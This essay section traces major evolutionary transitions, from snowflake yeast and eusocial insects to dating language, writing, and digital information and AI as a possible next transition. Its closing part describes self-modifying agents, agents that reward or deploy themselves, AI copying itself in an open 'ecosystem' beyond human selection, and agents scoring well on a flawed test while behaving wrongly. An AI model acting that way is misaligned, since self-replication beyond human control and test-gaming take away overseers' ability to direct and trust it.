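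A single mutation can make yeast multicellular. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that losing the gene *ACE2* is enough to produce snowflake yeast, which can evolve in as little as seven days. Multicellularity evolved just as readily in *Kluyveromyces lactis*, a yeast whose lineage split from that of baker's yeast about 100 Myr ago. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that clusters had evolved in all ten populations by the tenth round of selection.

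The clusters soon had their own life cycle, in which they reproduced by shedding branches, but only after reaching a minimum size. When Ratcliff and colleagues selected for faster sinking, the clusters' average size at reproduction more than doubled within 35 transfers.

A simple division of labor also evolved. Some cells died and became weak points where branches could break off. In one population, new clusters shrank from 40% of their parent's size after 14 transfers to less than 20% after 60, which let a parent produce more of them. When the team used acetate to kill more cells in the early clusters, these also shed smaller branches, which is good evidence that cell death caused the decrease in size.

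In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after the first step. They deleted *ACE2* from yeast, then selected 15 populations for larger size over 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and the largest were more than a millimeter across. The ten populations that used oxygen, which was scarce inside the clusters, stayed microscopic.

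The large clusters had to become stronger, because crowding inside a growing cluster normally breaks it apart. The cells evolved to be longer, which at first left more space between them. Later the branches became so tangled that a cluster held together even if some bonds between cells broke. The clusters were originally weaker than gelatin and evolved to be as tough as wood.

Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, followed ten of these populations for 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. By day 50, yeast with four copies of each chromosome instead of two had become dominant in all ten. The extra copies made cells larger and longer, which made the clusters bigger. When the team built four-copy yeast and competed it against two-copy yeast, the four-copy share rose from 53% to 82% in three days of selection for sinking.

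Doubled genomes in yeast usually shrink back within a few hundred generations, but these lasted for the rest of the experiment. To find out why, Tong and colleagues took yeast from day 1,000 and grew it for 70 days on a solid surface, where small clusters do better. Of 40 populations, 22 lost some of their extra DNA, so selection for larger clusters had evidently preserved it. After the genomes doubled, gains and losses of individual chromosomes helped clusters in the populations that could not use oxygen become visible to the naked eye.

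A physical process also kept large yeast clusters fed without any new adaptation. Nutrients diffuse too slowly to feed the interior of a cluster much larger than 50 micrometers. Narayanasamy, Bingham and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast*, found that large clusters make the surrounding liquid lighter by consuming sugar and releasing alcohol and carbon dioxide. The lighter liquid rises and draws fresh liquid in from the sides, which allowed clusters a millimeter wide to keep growing exponentially.

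These experiments make it hard to argue that simple multicellularity is improbable. The yeast experiments had favorable conditions, since baker's yeast descends from fungi that grew as multicellular threads, and few natural environments select so consistently for sinking. But Ratcliff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the single-celled alga *Chlorella* evolved eight-celled clusters after researchers added a small-mouthed predator. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity* suggests that clustering could at first spread without being selected for, as a side effect of mutations with other benefits.

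The experiments provide much less evidence about complex multicellularity. Even the largest clusters have no tissues or organs, and their dying cells are a much simpler form of specialization than the many cell types in an animal. But 5,000 generations is very little time, so the absence of tissues does not show that they are hard to evolve. *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity* raises the remaining question of why, if becoming multicellular is so easy, the complex groups that now dominate took so long to diversify.

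### Eusocial insects, shrimps and mole-rats

According to *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies leads to the false perception*, a species is eusocial if its generations overlap, group members care for the young together, and many members are temporarily or permanently sterile. A stricter definition requires workers to develop into a distinct physical caste before adulthood and never to mate.

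*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* counts eight origins of eusociality in the Hymenoptera, the order of ants, bees and wasps. Termites evolved it separately. *The complete mitochondrial genome of the eusocial sponge-dwelling snapping shrimp Synalpheus microneptunus* reports at least four origins in shrimps that live inside sponges, and *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports at least two in African mole-rats. The total is therefore at least 15, and counting some aphids, thrips and beetles would raise it further.

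The shrimps and mole-rats count as eusocial only under the loose definition. Shrimp workers are not sterile. In the laboratory studies that *The naked truth* describes, fewer than 1% of naked mole-rats were able to breed, but the others do not form a fixed caste before maturity. Even some ants don't fit neatly under the strict definition, as the title of *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* indicates.

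Termites probably became eusocial about 150 Ma, and ants between about 150 and 100 Ma. Honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees seem to have inherited eusociality from an ancestor that lived roughly 90–80 Ma, while some sweat bees evolved it within about the last 35 Myr. Eusocial shrimps are more recent still, because their group began to diversify only 7–5 Ma.

The rate at which eusociality originates differs greatly between groups. The shrimps evolved it four times in 7 Myr, or once every 1.75 Myr. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* describes bees that have been social for about 100 Myr but have evolved true worker castes only twice, or once every 50 Myr. Part of the difference comes from applying a stricter definition of eusociality to the bees. The shrimps' rate is also unrepresentative, because biologists single them out for having so many eusocial species.

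### Does eusociality require monogamy?

Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives the condition under which a worker passes on more of her genes by helping relatives than by breeding:

*b* × *r*<sub>sib</sub> > *c* × *r*<sub>off</sub>

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings she raises, *c* is the number of offspring she gives up, and the two *r* terms are her relatedness to siblings and to offspring. If her mother mates with only one male for life, both *r* terms average 1/2, and selection favors helping whenever *b* is greater than *c*. If her mother mates equally with two unrelated males, average relatedness to siblings falls to 3/8. The worker must then raise more than four extra siblings for every three offspring she gives up.

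The biologist Jacobus Boomsma concludes that strict lifetime monogamy was necessary for permanent worker castes to evolve. Such monogamy makes siblings as valuable as offspring in every generation, so even a small gain in efficiency favors helping. All eight eusocial lineages of Hymenoptera seem to descend from ancestors whose queens mated once, which supports his conclusion. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that most of their solitary relatives probably mated once too, in which case the eight lineages would have had monogamous ancestors even if monogamy made no difference to the evolution of workers.

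Researchers still dispute whether monogamy is strictly necessary for eusociality to evolve. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, rejects a model in which mothers turn daughters into helpers by underfeeding them, even when queens mate several times. He says the model describes situations that have not occurred in nature. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that eusociality could evolve when queens have two or three mates if helpers made a colony productive enough. But at the productivity the study measured in a paper wasp, eusociality could evolve only with single mating.

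Monogamy is not sufficient for eusociality, since many monogamous insects have remained solitary. Bourke points out that a daughter in an insect family might do better by mating and replacing her mother than by remaining a worker. This conflict is a further obstacle that identical cells in a young multicellular body do not face, which may help to explain why eusociality is rarer than simple multicellularity.

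No human ancestor was eusocial in the strict sense, so every known origin of eusociality counts as evidence about its rate.

### Are unique transitions really unique?

Some transitions may seem to have happened only once because all the other lineages that made them died out. Mills and colleagues take this argument from the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who compared innovations that evolved once with innovations that evolved repeatedly. Those that evolved once were significantly more likely to be older than 0.54 Ga, as expected if other lineages with the same innovations had gone extinct over time. Vermeij also looked at recent innovations that evolved several times, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between 50% and 75% of the groups that evolved them independently and left fossils contained five species or fewer, and such small groups can easily go extinct.

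The amoeba *Paulinella*, the second lineage known to have acquired plastids, has only three known photosynthetic species, whereas the older plastid lineage includes more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognized it as a separate origin of plastids.

A transition that happened many times can look unique because only one lineage survived, but this is likely only when extinction rates are high. Suppose a transition happened ten times and each lineage had a 10% chance of surviving to the present. If at least one survived, there is about a 60% chance that exactly one did. If each lineage instead had a 50% chance of surviving, that probability falls to about 1%.

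Alternatively, the first lineage to make a transition may have prevented others from following. Mills and colleagues give the example of living on light, which evolved at least twice in bacteria, once using chlorophyll and once using retinal, a pigment related to vitamin A. One system makes better use of the available light and the other of protein, so neither can displace the other, but each may prevent new versions of itself from evolving. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. For instance, oxygen from photosynthesis would now make it very difficult for life to start again.

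These explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence that they apply to the eukaryotic cell. Vermeij suggested that several similar partnerships between archaea and bacteria existed before LECA, but nobody has identified a fossil of one. Other biologists have called it ecologically naive to suppose that LECA's descendants outcompeted all such rivals. New multicellular lineages also kept appearing in a world that already had many, so the success of existing lineages does not always block new ones.

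Lost lineages can only make the true number of origins higher than the known number. The evidence that simple multicellularity evolved easily is therefore secure, and the evidence that eusociality did is secure to a lesser degree. The single known origin of the eukaryotic cell is compatible with either an easy transition or an extremely hard one.

### Which origin should the timeline use?

A transition with many origins has many possible dates. Listing all of them would make the transitions falsely appear to accelerate, because recent lineages have had less time to die out. If half of all new multicellular lineages disappeared every 200 Myr, only one in 32 of those that arose a billion years ago would still exist. Even if new lineages had always appeared at the same rate, most of the survivors would have arisen recently.

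Choosing one origin avoids this, but which origin is chosen can reverse the trend. The table dates the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) to 1.75 Ga and the first insect societies to 0.15 Ga.

| Date used for multicellularity | Interval since LECA | Interval to insect societies | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simple forms, 1.64 Ga | 0.11 Gyr | 1.49 Gyr | 14 |
| Red algae, 1.05 Ga | 0.70 Gyr | 0.90 Gyr | 1.3 |
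| Animals, 0.70 Ga | 1.05 Gyr | 0.55 Gyr | 0.52 |
| Land plants, 0.47 Ga | 1.28 Gyr | 0.32 Gyr | 0.25 |

A timeline that goes from animals to termites is inconsistent. It follows the human line for multicellularity, although other lineages became multicellular much earlier, and then leaves that line to include insect societies. Animals are the natural choice for a history of human origins, and they are among the most complex multicellular organisms. A consistent timeline, however, would either use the first known origin of every transition, which puts multicellularity at 1.64 Ga, or follow only human ancestors, which removes eusociality and leaves about 0.7 Gyr between the first animals and language.

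## Dating language and cumulative culture

Speech leaves no fossils, so researchers date language from indirect evidence. Estimates range from about 100,000 to 2 million years ago, partly because researchers are dating different things.

Language meets the information criterion because it gave humans a second unlimited system of inheritance, alongside genes, that can transmit what people learn during their lives. A useful mutation spreads only through its carriers' descendants, over many generations, but a hunter who finds a better way to attach a spear point can tell the whole camp that evening.

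The capacity for language is the ability to learn a full language as a child. It could be much older than the use of language, just as people had brains capable of reading long before anyone invented writing.

In cumulative culture, people improve on what they learned from others until their skills exceed what any one person could have invented. This may not require language. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations they travelled further and got better at reaching fresh grass at high altitude.

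### The first split between living peoples

All living peoples have language, so their common ancestors probably had the capacity for it before they split into separate populations. If it had evolved later, we would expect some people today to have no language, or a fundamentally different kind of communication. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues used this argument in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) to set a latest date for the capacity.

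The earliest known split in the human population separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic estimates of its date, nine of them from whole genomes. They took the median of the upper limits and the median of the lower limits, and concluded that the split happened about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000 years.

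Ancient DNA suggests a much older split. Living Khoe-San people have mixed with other groups over roughly the last 1,400 years, which can make the split look more recent than it was. In *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (2025), Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues avoided this problem by sequencing DNA from people who lived in southern Africa up to 10,200 years ago. Using the seven best ancient genomes, they dated the split to between 310,000 and 240,000 years ago. A 2024 review, *Hunter–gatherer genetics research*, gives a similar range of 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, although Miyagawa and colleagues had dismissed an earlier estimate of 300,000 years as implausible.

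There may also have been no clean split. In *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023) tested several possible histories against 290 genomes, nearly all from living people. In the histories that fitted best, today's populations began to separate 135,000 to 120,000 years ago. Before that, two or more slightly different populations had exchanged members for hundreds of thousands of years. Ragsdale and colleagues think older estimates of the split come from forcing this history into a simple branching tree.

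Continued contact would weaken Miyagawa and colleagues' argument, because a capacity that evolved after the split could still have reached everyone through interbreeding. In one of Ragsdale and colleagues' best models, about four in 100,000 lineages moved each generation between the ancestors of the Nama, a Khoe-San people, and those of East Africans. For a population of 10,000, that is roughly 1,400 migrants in 100,000 years. A gene variant that raises its carriers' reproductive success by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading from a single migrant, so it would almost certainly have spread from at least one of the 1,400. A capacity that depended on many genes working together would have spread less easily.

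Jakobsson and colleagues, however, found no clear sign of gene flow into southern Africa from the east or west between about 150,000 and 1,400 years ago. If they are right, the capacity for language is probably at least 240,000 years old. If Ragsdale and colleagues are right, 135,000 years is a reasonable minimum but not a strict one.

Either date is hard to reconcile with the older idea that language appeared about 40,000 years ago, when art became common. *Q&A: What is human language, when did it evolve and why should we care?* points out that most of the evidence for that idea comes from Europe. People had already spread from Africa to other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago, so the idea does not explain how they all acquired language.

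### Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*

Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language. If so, the simplest explanation is that Neanderthals and modern humans inherited it from their common ancestor, about 500,000 years ago.

Genetic and fossil evidence makes it likely that Neanderthals had some kind of speech, but doesn't show how complex it was. Neanderthals had the same version of the FOXP2 protein as living people, and damage to the gene for it causes severe speech problems. A Neanderthal skeleton from Kebara in Israel has a modern-looking hyoid, the bone that anchors the tongue. But many other genes affect speech, and a creature could make the right sounds without having grammar.

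*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) considers an even earlier date for language, suggesting that it may have been necessary for the Acheulean to appear at all. *Homo erectus* made Acheulean tools, such as hand-axes, from about 1.8 Ma. Its frontal lobes began to change shape after 1.7 Ma, in a region that includes Broca's area, which helps people produce speech and understand language. In experiments, people learned stone toolmaking better when someone taught them, especially in words.

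The experiments show that words help modern volunteers with toolmaking, but these volunteers have relied on language since childhood, so the results do not show that *Homo erectus* needed it. Brain scans are also ambiguous evidence. Making Acheulean tools activates areas linked to language, which Key takes as a sign that the two abilities evolved together. But selection for better toolmaking could have changed those areas before anyone spoke.

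### Pigments, beads and engravings

Some archaeologists date language from objects that seem to have had symbolic meaning. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, date when several kinds became established.

| Practice | First established, years ago |
|---|---|
| Selecting minerals for use as pigments | 500,000 |
| Wearing natural objects as ornaments | 140,000 |
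| Engraving abstract patterns | 110,000 |
| Making pierced or grooved beads | 80,000 |
| Painting or carving recognizable subjects | 45,000–40,000 |

Miyagawa and colleagues note that symbolic practices became routine only after about 100,000 years ago, and propose that language triggered the change. If the capacity for language was in place by 135,000 years ago, the delay was at least 35,000 years. If the capacity is more than 240,000 years old, the delay was at least 140,000 years, and language seems a less likely trigger unless people began to speak long after they were able to.

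A bead that marks someone's status works only if other people understand what it means. Language makes this much easier, though people could perhaps learn such a convention by example. The routine use of symbols by about 100,000 years ago is therefore reasonable evidence that people were talking by then.

Symbolic objects are evidence that their makers were capable of symbolic thought, but a lack of such objects is much weaker evidence that a population was not. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes looked at what present-day African foragers make and use. These foragers have the same mental abilities as anyone else, but some groups would leave few lasting traces of symbolic behavior because they move often and use perishable materials.

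### When did skills begin to accumulate?

Stone tools survive much better than beads or wood, and archaeologists can often work out how someone made them. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used stone tools to estimate when people came to depend on cumulative culture. They counted the distinct steps needed to make each type of tool. For comparison, they counted the steps in tools made without cumulative culture, by nonhuman primates, by people who had never worked stone before, and in random flaking experiments. These took one to six steps.

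The table combines figures from Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

| Period | Steps per tool | Compared with the baseline of 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 Ma | 2–4 | Within it |
| 1.8–0.6 Ma | 4–7 | Overlaps it and slightly exceeds it |
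| After 0.6 Ma | 5–18 | Mostly well above it |

Paige and Perreault conclude that people relied on cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago. Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, so cumulative culture may well have begun before their lineage separated from ours.

The result is best read as the latest date by which cumulative culture began. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people might have developed ropes, nets or wooden structures through cumulative culture earlier, without leaving any trace. The baseline may also be too high, since the novices who worked stone in the experiments had grown up with modern technology.

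Complexity can also be measured by how actions nest inside larger routines, rather than by counting steps. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) used this approach and found that Acheulean toolmaking was more complex than both chimpanzee tool use and the earlier Oldowan toolmaking. This suggests that an important change may have happened before 600,000 years ago, but a clever individual might be able to invent even a deeply nested routine.

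Complexity may also be an unreliable sign of cumulative culture. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that two studies often cited as evidence of cumulative human culture do not show rising complexity. One counted scientific achievements and the other traced how inventions grew out of earlier ones. Some improvements simplify a technique, and these would not show up in a count of steps.

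Other research generally supports a late start. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) argues that individuals could have worked out on their own how to make early stone tools. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) suggests that hand-axes may not have been fully cultural. If people learned to make both hand-axes and later tools from one another, it is unclear why change sped up so much after hand-axes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago.

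*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It emphasizes tools made from several parts, such as stone-tipped spears, because attaching the stone is very difficult to learn just by watching.

### Did language appear suddenly?

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky think that the core of language appeared suddenly. They reduce grammar to one operation, called Merge, which joins two units into a larger one that can itself be joined to others. For example, it can join "the" and "dog", and then join "the dog" to "barked". Repeating Merge can produce an unlimited number of sentences. Berwick and Chomsky argue that Merge could not exist in a partial form, so it must have arisen in a single step.

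*The mystery of language evolution* (2014) rejects stone tools as evidence about grammar. It argues that people could have made quite complex tools without modern minds, and that tools improved only sporadically until very recently. This is a fair criticism of attempts to date grammar from tools, but it leaves the view that grammar appeared suddenly with little direct evidence.

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes a further difficulty: language is very useful once everyone has it but does not obviously help the first person to have it. One answer is that grammar first improved thinking. In the linguist Riny Huybregts's version, which Miyagawa and colleagues discuss, the capacity for language existed before 125,000 years ago but people began to use it for communication only later. If so, under the information criterion the transition began when people started to speak, not when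 the capacity arose, because unspoken thoughts are not passed on.

On the gradual view, simple words came long before grammar. Szathmáry suggests three stages. In the first, words helped groups drive predators away from carcasses. The second was protolanguage, a vocabulary without grammar. In the third, full grammar developed as groups with different cultures competed. *Communication for collaborative computation* (Dor, 2023) explains why grammar might have followed. As people strung more words together, listeners found it harder to tell what they meant, so speakers gradually developed rules that made long strings clear.

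Colagè and d'Errico looked for signs of gradual change in how people taught one another. With advice from specialists, they scored ways of teaching 103 practices, from using stone hammers to writing number symbols, and gave the highest score to the simplest method that would be enough for each. Many of the oldest practices could be learned by watching from nearby. Deliberate demonstration was the most important method from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago, and explanation had replaced it as the most important by 300,000 to 200,000 years ago.

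They conclude that people could explain things effectively by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with a mixture of words and gestures, and that modern language emerged between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. When they randomly shifted two thirds of the dates by 10% or 20%, the order of the practices barely changed. The scores are a bigger weakness than the dates, since they depend on what modern researchers think a learner would need. The scorers probably also knew roughly how old many of the practices were, which could have influenced their scores.

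Colagè and d'Errico found no abrupt change at any point, and think this rules out a single biological change as the origin of modern thinking. That conclusion is too strong, because the archaeological record could look gradual even if the capacity for grammar had appeared overnight. People would still have needed time to build up a vocabulary and find new uses for it.

### One human transition or two?

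Dor proposes that human evolution contains two major transitions. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry linked cumulative culture to grammatical language. Dor sees early signs of cumulative culture by 2 Ma and clear ones by about 1 Ma, including big-game hunting, cooking and complex tools, but he thinks language appeared only about 500,000 years ago. On his dating, something else must have supported these activities.

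Dor's candidate is mimesis, a term he takes from the psychologist Merlin Donald. It covers ways of communicating with the body, such as pointing, demonstration and mime. Someone teaching a knot can tie it slowly, repeat a difficult stage and show a common mistake, all without words. Dor thinks that early *Homo erectus* began to communicate this way and that human communities depended on it by about 500,000 years ago.

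Mimesis works well only when both people can see or hear what they are communicating about. Dor suggests that language began when people started to communicate about things that only one of them could perceive. For example, one person might point at an animal that a tree hides from the other. If the second person trusts the first and imagines the animal, the gesture still communicates. Words later made this kind of communication far more efficient.

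The main difficulty for Dor's proposal is the date of cumulative culture. Hunting and cooking show that people cooperated and learned from one another, but not that their skills had gone beyond what one person could invent. If cumulative culture began close to Paige and Perreault's date of 600,000 years ago, most of the gap that mimesis was meant to fill disappears.

It is also doubtful that mimesis meets the information criterion as clearly as language does. It passes on skills, but without words and grammar its range of messages is much narrower, which makes it closer to limited heredity. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* warns that people tend to see a major transition in any change that makes humans special. Counting mimesis would add an interval of about 1.5 Myr to the end of the list, making it look more like an accelerating one.

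### Writing

Before writing, knowledge that nobody remembered was usually lost. A written text can outlast everyone who knows what it says. A scribe can also copy it letter by letter without understanding it, which is closer to how cells copy genes than to how people retell a story.

Writing developed from simpler ways of keeping records. Colagè and d'Errico date records built up one mark at a time to about 44,000 years ago, and number symbols to about 6,000 years ago. Writing that could represent speech appeared in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago, and people in China and Central America later invented it independently.

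Read literally, the 1995 rule gives writing a good claim to be a major transition. Jablonka and Lamb count the genetic code as a transition only because it stores information in a new way, and writing does this while also letting people learn from authors they never met. Robin and colleagues likewise count information stored outside the body as a separate level.

The biological lists nevertheless stop at language. Writing mostly records what people could already say, so it did not create a new unlimited system of inheritance. It also did not produce a new kind of individual, and societies without it have had rich cumulative cultures. These are good reasons to treat writing as an extension of language. But if digital storage belongs on the list because it is a new form of storage, writing does too.

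### How much the date of language matters

The table shows how different dates for the last transition affect the intervals on either side, with the first insect societies at 150 Ma.

| Date used | What it marks | Interval since insect societies | Time to the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Ma | Start of mimesis, from Dor | 148 Myr | 2 Myr |
| 0.6 Ma | Latest start of cumulative culture, from Paige and Perreault | 149.4 Myr | 0.6 Myr |
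| 0.5 Ma | Language in the common ancestor with Neanderthals, from Dediu and Levinson | 149.5 Myr | 0.5 Myr |
| 0.135 Ma | Latest date for the capacity, from Miyagawa and colleagues | 149.9 Myr | 0.135 Myr |
| 0.1 Ma | End of the period in which modern language emerged, from Colagè and d'Errico | 149.9 Myr | 0.1 Myr |

Moving the date of language from 2 Ma to 0.1 Ma lengthens the interval between the first insect societies and language by only about 1%, far less than the uncertainty about when insect societies began. On a timeline of human ancestors alone, the previous event is the origin of animals at about 0.7 Ga, and the interval lengthens by 0.3%. But the time since language becomes twenty times shorter.

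## Digital information and AI as a possible next transition

In his 1997 interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith called the electronic revolution "the transition we're now living through", because people had begun to pass information electronically to one another and to later generations. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1999) repeated the idea more cautiously in the first chapter of *The origins of life*, where they named language as the most recent transition but added that "we may today be living through yet another major transition".

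They did not develop the idea, and Szathmáry's 2015 list still ended with language. Other biologists have since argued that digital information qualifies as a major transition, and Szathmáry warned in 2026 that AI might qualify. Digital storage and AI need separate tests, because a computer can store and copy information without AI.

### How much digital information is there?

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, argue that a major transition merging technology, biology and society is already under way. They point partly to the growth of digital storage, which they compare with DNA by counting four bases as one byte.

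| Store of information | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| One genome for every living person | 1 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| All digital storage in 2014 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| All the DNA in all cells on Earth | 1.3 × 10<sup>37</sup> |

In 2014, digital storage held about 500 times as much data as it would take to record everyone's genome, but all the DNA on Earth held about 2.6 million billion times as much as digital storage did.

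Gillings and colleagues estimated that digital storage would match the total information in DNA in about 110 years if it kept growing at 30–38% a year. It would take about that long at 38%, but about 135 years at 30%. At these rates, digital storage would reach 120–240 zettabytes (1 zettabyte is 10<sup>21</sup> bytes) by the end of 2026, less than one part in 50 trillion of the total for DNA.

Growth on this scale would run into physical limits. All the DNA on Earth weighs more than 50 billion tonnes, so even a storage medium as compact as DNA would have to weigh that much to hold as much information. Gillings and colleagues accept that digital storage cannot keep expanding without more energy or a major technical advance.

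The comparison also counts copies. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genome, and many computers hold the same films and programs, so neither total shows how much distinct information exists. More importantly, the information criterion does not depend on the amount stored. DNA was a new way to store genes even when only a few cells had it.

### What is new about digital storage?

One possible answer is accuracy. Gillings and colleagues give error rates of one in 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> for RNA, one in 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> for DNA, and as low as one in 10<sup>17</sup> for digital copying. Computers achieve this by storing extra symbols that reveal mistakes. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of being wrong. If a computer keeps three copies of every bit and uses the majority value, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies are wrong,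 which happens about three times in a trillion. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that more efficient codes can make errors arbitrarily rare, as long as the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity.

By Eigen's formula, an error rate of one in 10<sup>17</sup> would allow a message ten million times as long as the best rate for DNA does. Digital copying is far faster and far more accurate than writing, but it improves something people could already do. Language had already made cultural inheritance unlimited, and printing had made copying accurate enough for long texts to last for centuries. An alphabet also corrects some errors, since a scribe can usually tell what a smudged letter was.

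Machine reading is a better candidate. A computer can carry out a program's instructions without anyone understanding them, whereas a book has no effect until someone reads it. Gillings and colleagues mention programs that set prices, assign work to employees and choose what people see online. Machine reading resembles the genetic code, which lets a cell turn the information in its genes into working proteins. It is older than electronics, since punched cards controlled looms in the early 1800s. But a loom could only weave the pattern on its cards, while a computer program can write another program.

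Robin and colleagues make the same distinction. They group electronic records with writing and reserve their separate level of "dark" information for what algorithms create, such as the matches a face-recognition system finds.

Digital files can also carry genes. Biologists have stored a bacterium's genome on a computer and built a working copy from chemicals. The copy still needed an existing cell to run it, so the new bacteria inherited their membranes in the usual way. This is still a rare laboratory technique, but it is a new route for genetic inheritance.

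Gillings and colleagues also think digital information evolves. People copy some videos and messages billions of times and ignore others, much as some genes leave more copies than others. They add that most of the changes are deliberate, as when someone edits a Wikipedia page. But culture already worked this way, since people have always repeated some stories more than others and improved them in the telling. Digital storage by itself is therefore best treated as an extension of writing. Programs that act on information, especially those that can change themselves, are more plausibly something new.

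### How AI could evolve

In their 1999 book, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed counting something as alive if it belongs to a population with multiplication, variation and heredity, because such a population can evolve everything else we associate with life. They also pointed out that only an object's history shows whether it is an organism or an artefact. An artefact is made by entities unlike itself, as cars are made by people.

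By this definition, AI systems are artefacts as long as people design them. In April 2026 the biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Szathmáry warned in *PNAS* that this may soon change with "evolvable AI", meaning systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, mentions developments in this direction such as programs that search for better prompts or models by trial and selection, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AI that writes code for robots and software.

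AI also has a form of inheritance that people lack, since a teacher cannot copy the connections in her brain into a student's. An AI model stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Anyone with the file of weights can make an exact copy of the model that has all the original's skills without having to learn them. Developers can also train a copy further or merge two models into one.

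The best argument for counting AI as a transition under the information criterion is that copying a model's weights passes on a skill itself, while language passes on descriptions of it. The argument is weaker for successive generations of models, because developers often train a new model from scratch. The new model inherits training data and methods from its predecessors, which is closer to how people learn from books.

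Some current systems go further and modify themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. A newer research agent, AIDE<sup>2</sup>, also rewrites its own code repeatedly.

Lo and Zhao's other example is less clearly evolution of AI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents working together had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents tried different approaches, shared partial results and built on the promising ones. They reached a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 writing it in a form a computer could check. But the agents selected and improved ideas, and did not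 themselves leave modified offspring.

### The speed of learned inheritance

Biological evolution normally depends on useful mutations arising, while AI systems can pass on improvements they have learned or designed. Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". Lo and Zhao's model shows the source of this advantage.

In the model, each generation faces one of two environments at random, the first with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. A fraction *f* of a lineage behaves in a way that succeeds only in the first environment, and the rest behave in a way that succeeds only in the second. Individuals with the wrong behavior leave no offspring. In the long run the lineage grows fastest if *f* equals *p*. Any other value lowers the average logarithm of its growth in each generation by

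*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If *p* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.08, or 8% of growth per generation. If one individual in a million has the best behavior and passes it on unchanged, its descendants will take about 170 generations on average to make up half the population. If instead all individuals learn, their offspring inherit what they learned, and each generation halves the remaining difference between *f* and *p*, the loss falls below 0.2% in three generations.

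In Lo and Zhao's fastest case, agents also produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Each extra variant helps less than the one before. The gain in speed levels off on hard problems, and on easy ones it grows at most with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds no more than going from 10 to 100.

All of this assumes that the test measures the right thing. If it doesn't, trying more variants leads the agents to the wrong behavior sooner, even as their scores improve. Natural selection can correct the mistake in the model, because it acts on how well the agents really do, but this may take a long time.

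### Breeding and escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings in which AI could evolve. In the "breeder" setting, people choose which systems to copy and which traits to select for, as farmers do with cattle. In the "ecosystem" setting, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those best at spreading become more common.

Breeders can select AI for obedience, but selection in an ecosystem favors any variant that leaves more copies, whether or not it is useful to people. Such a variant could be harmful without being intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the behavior of mammals.

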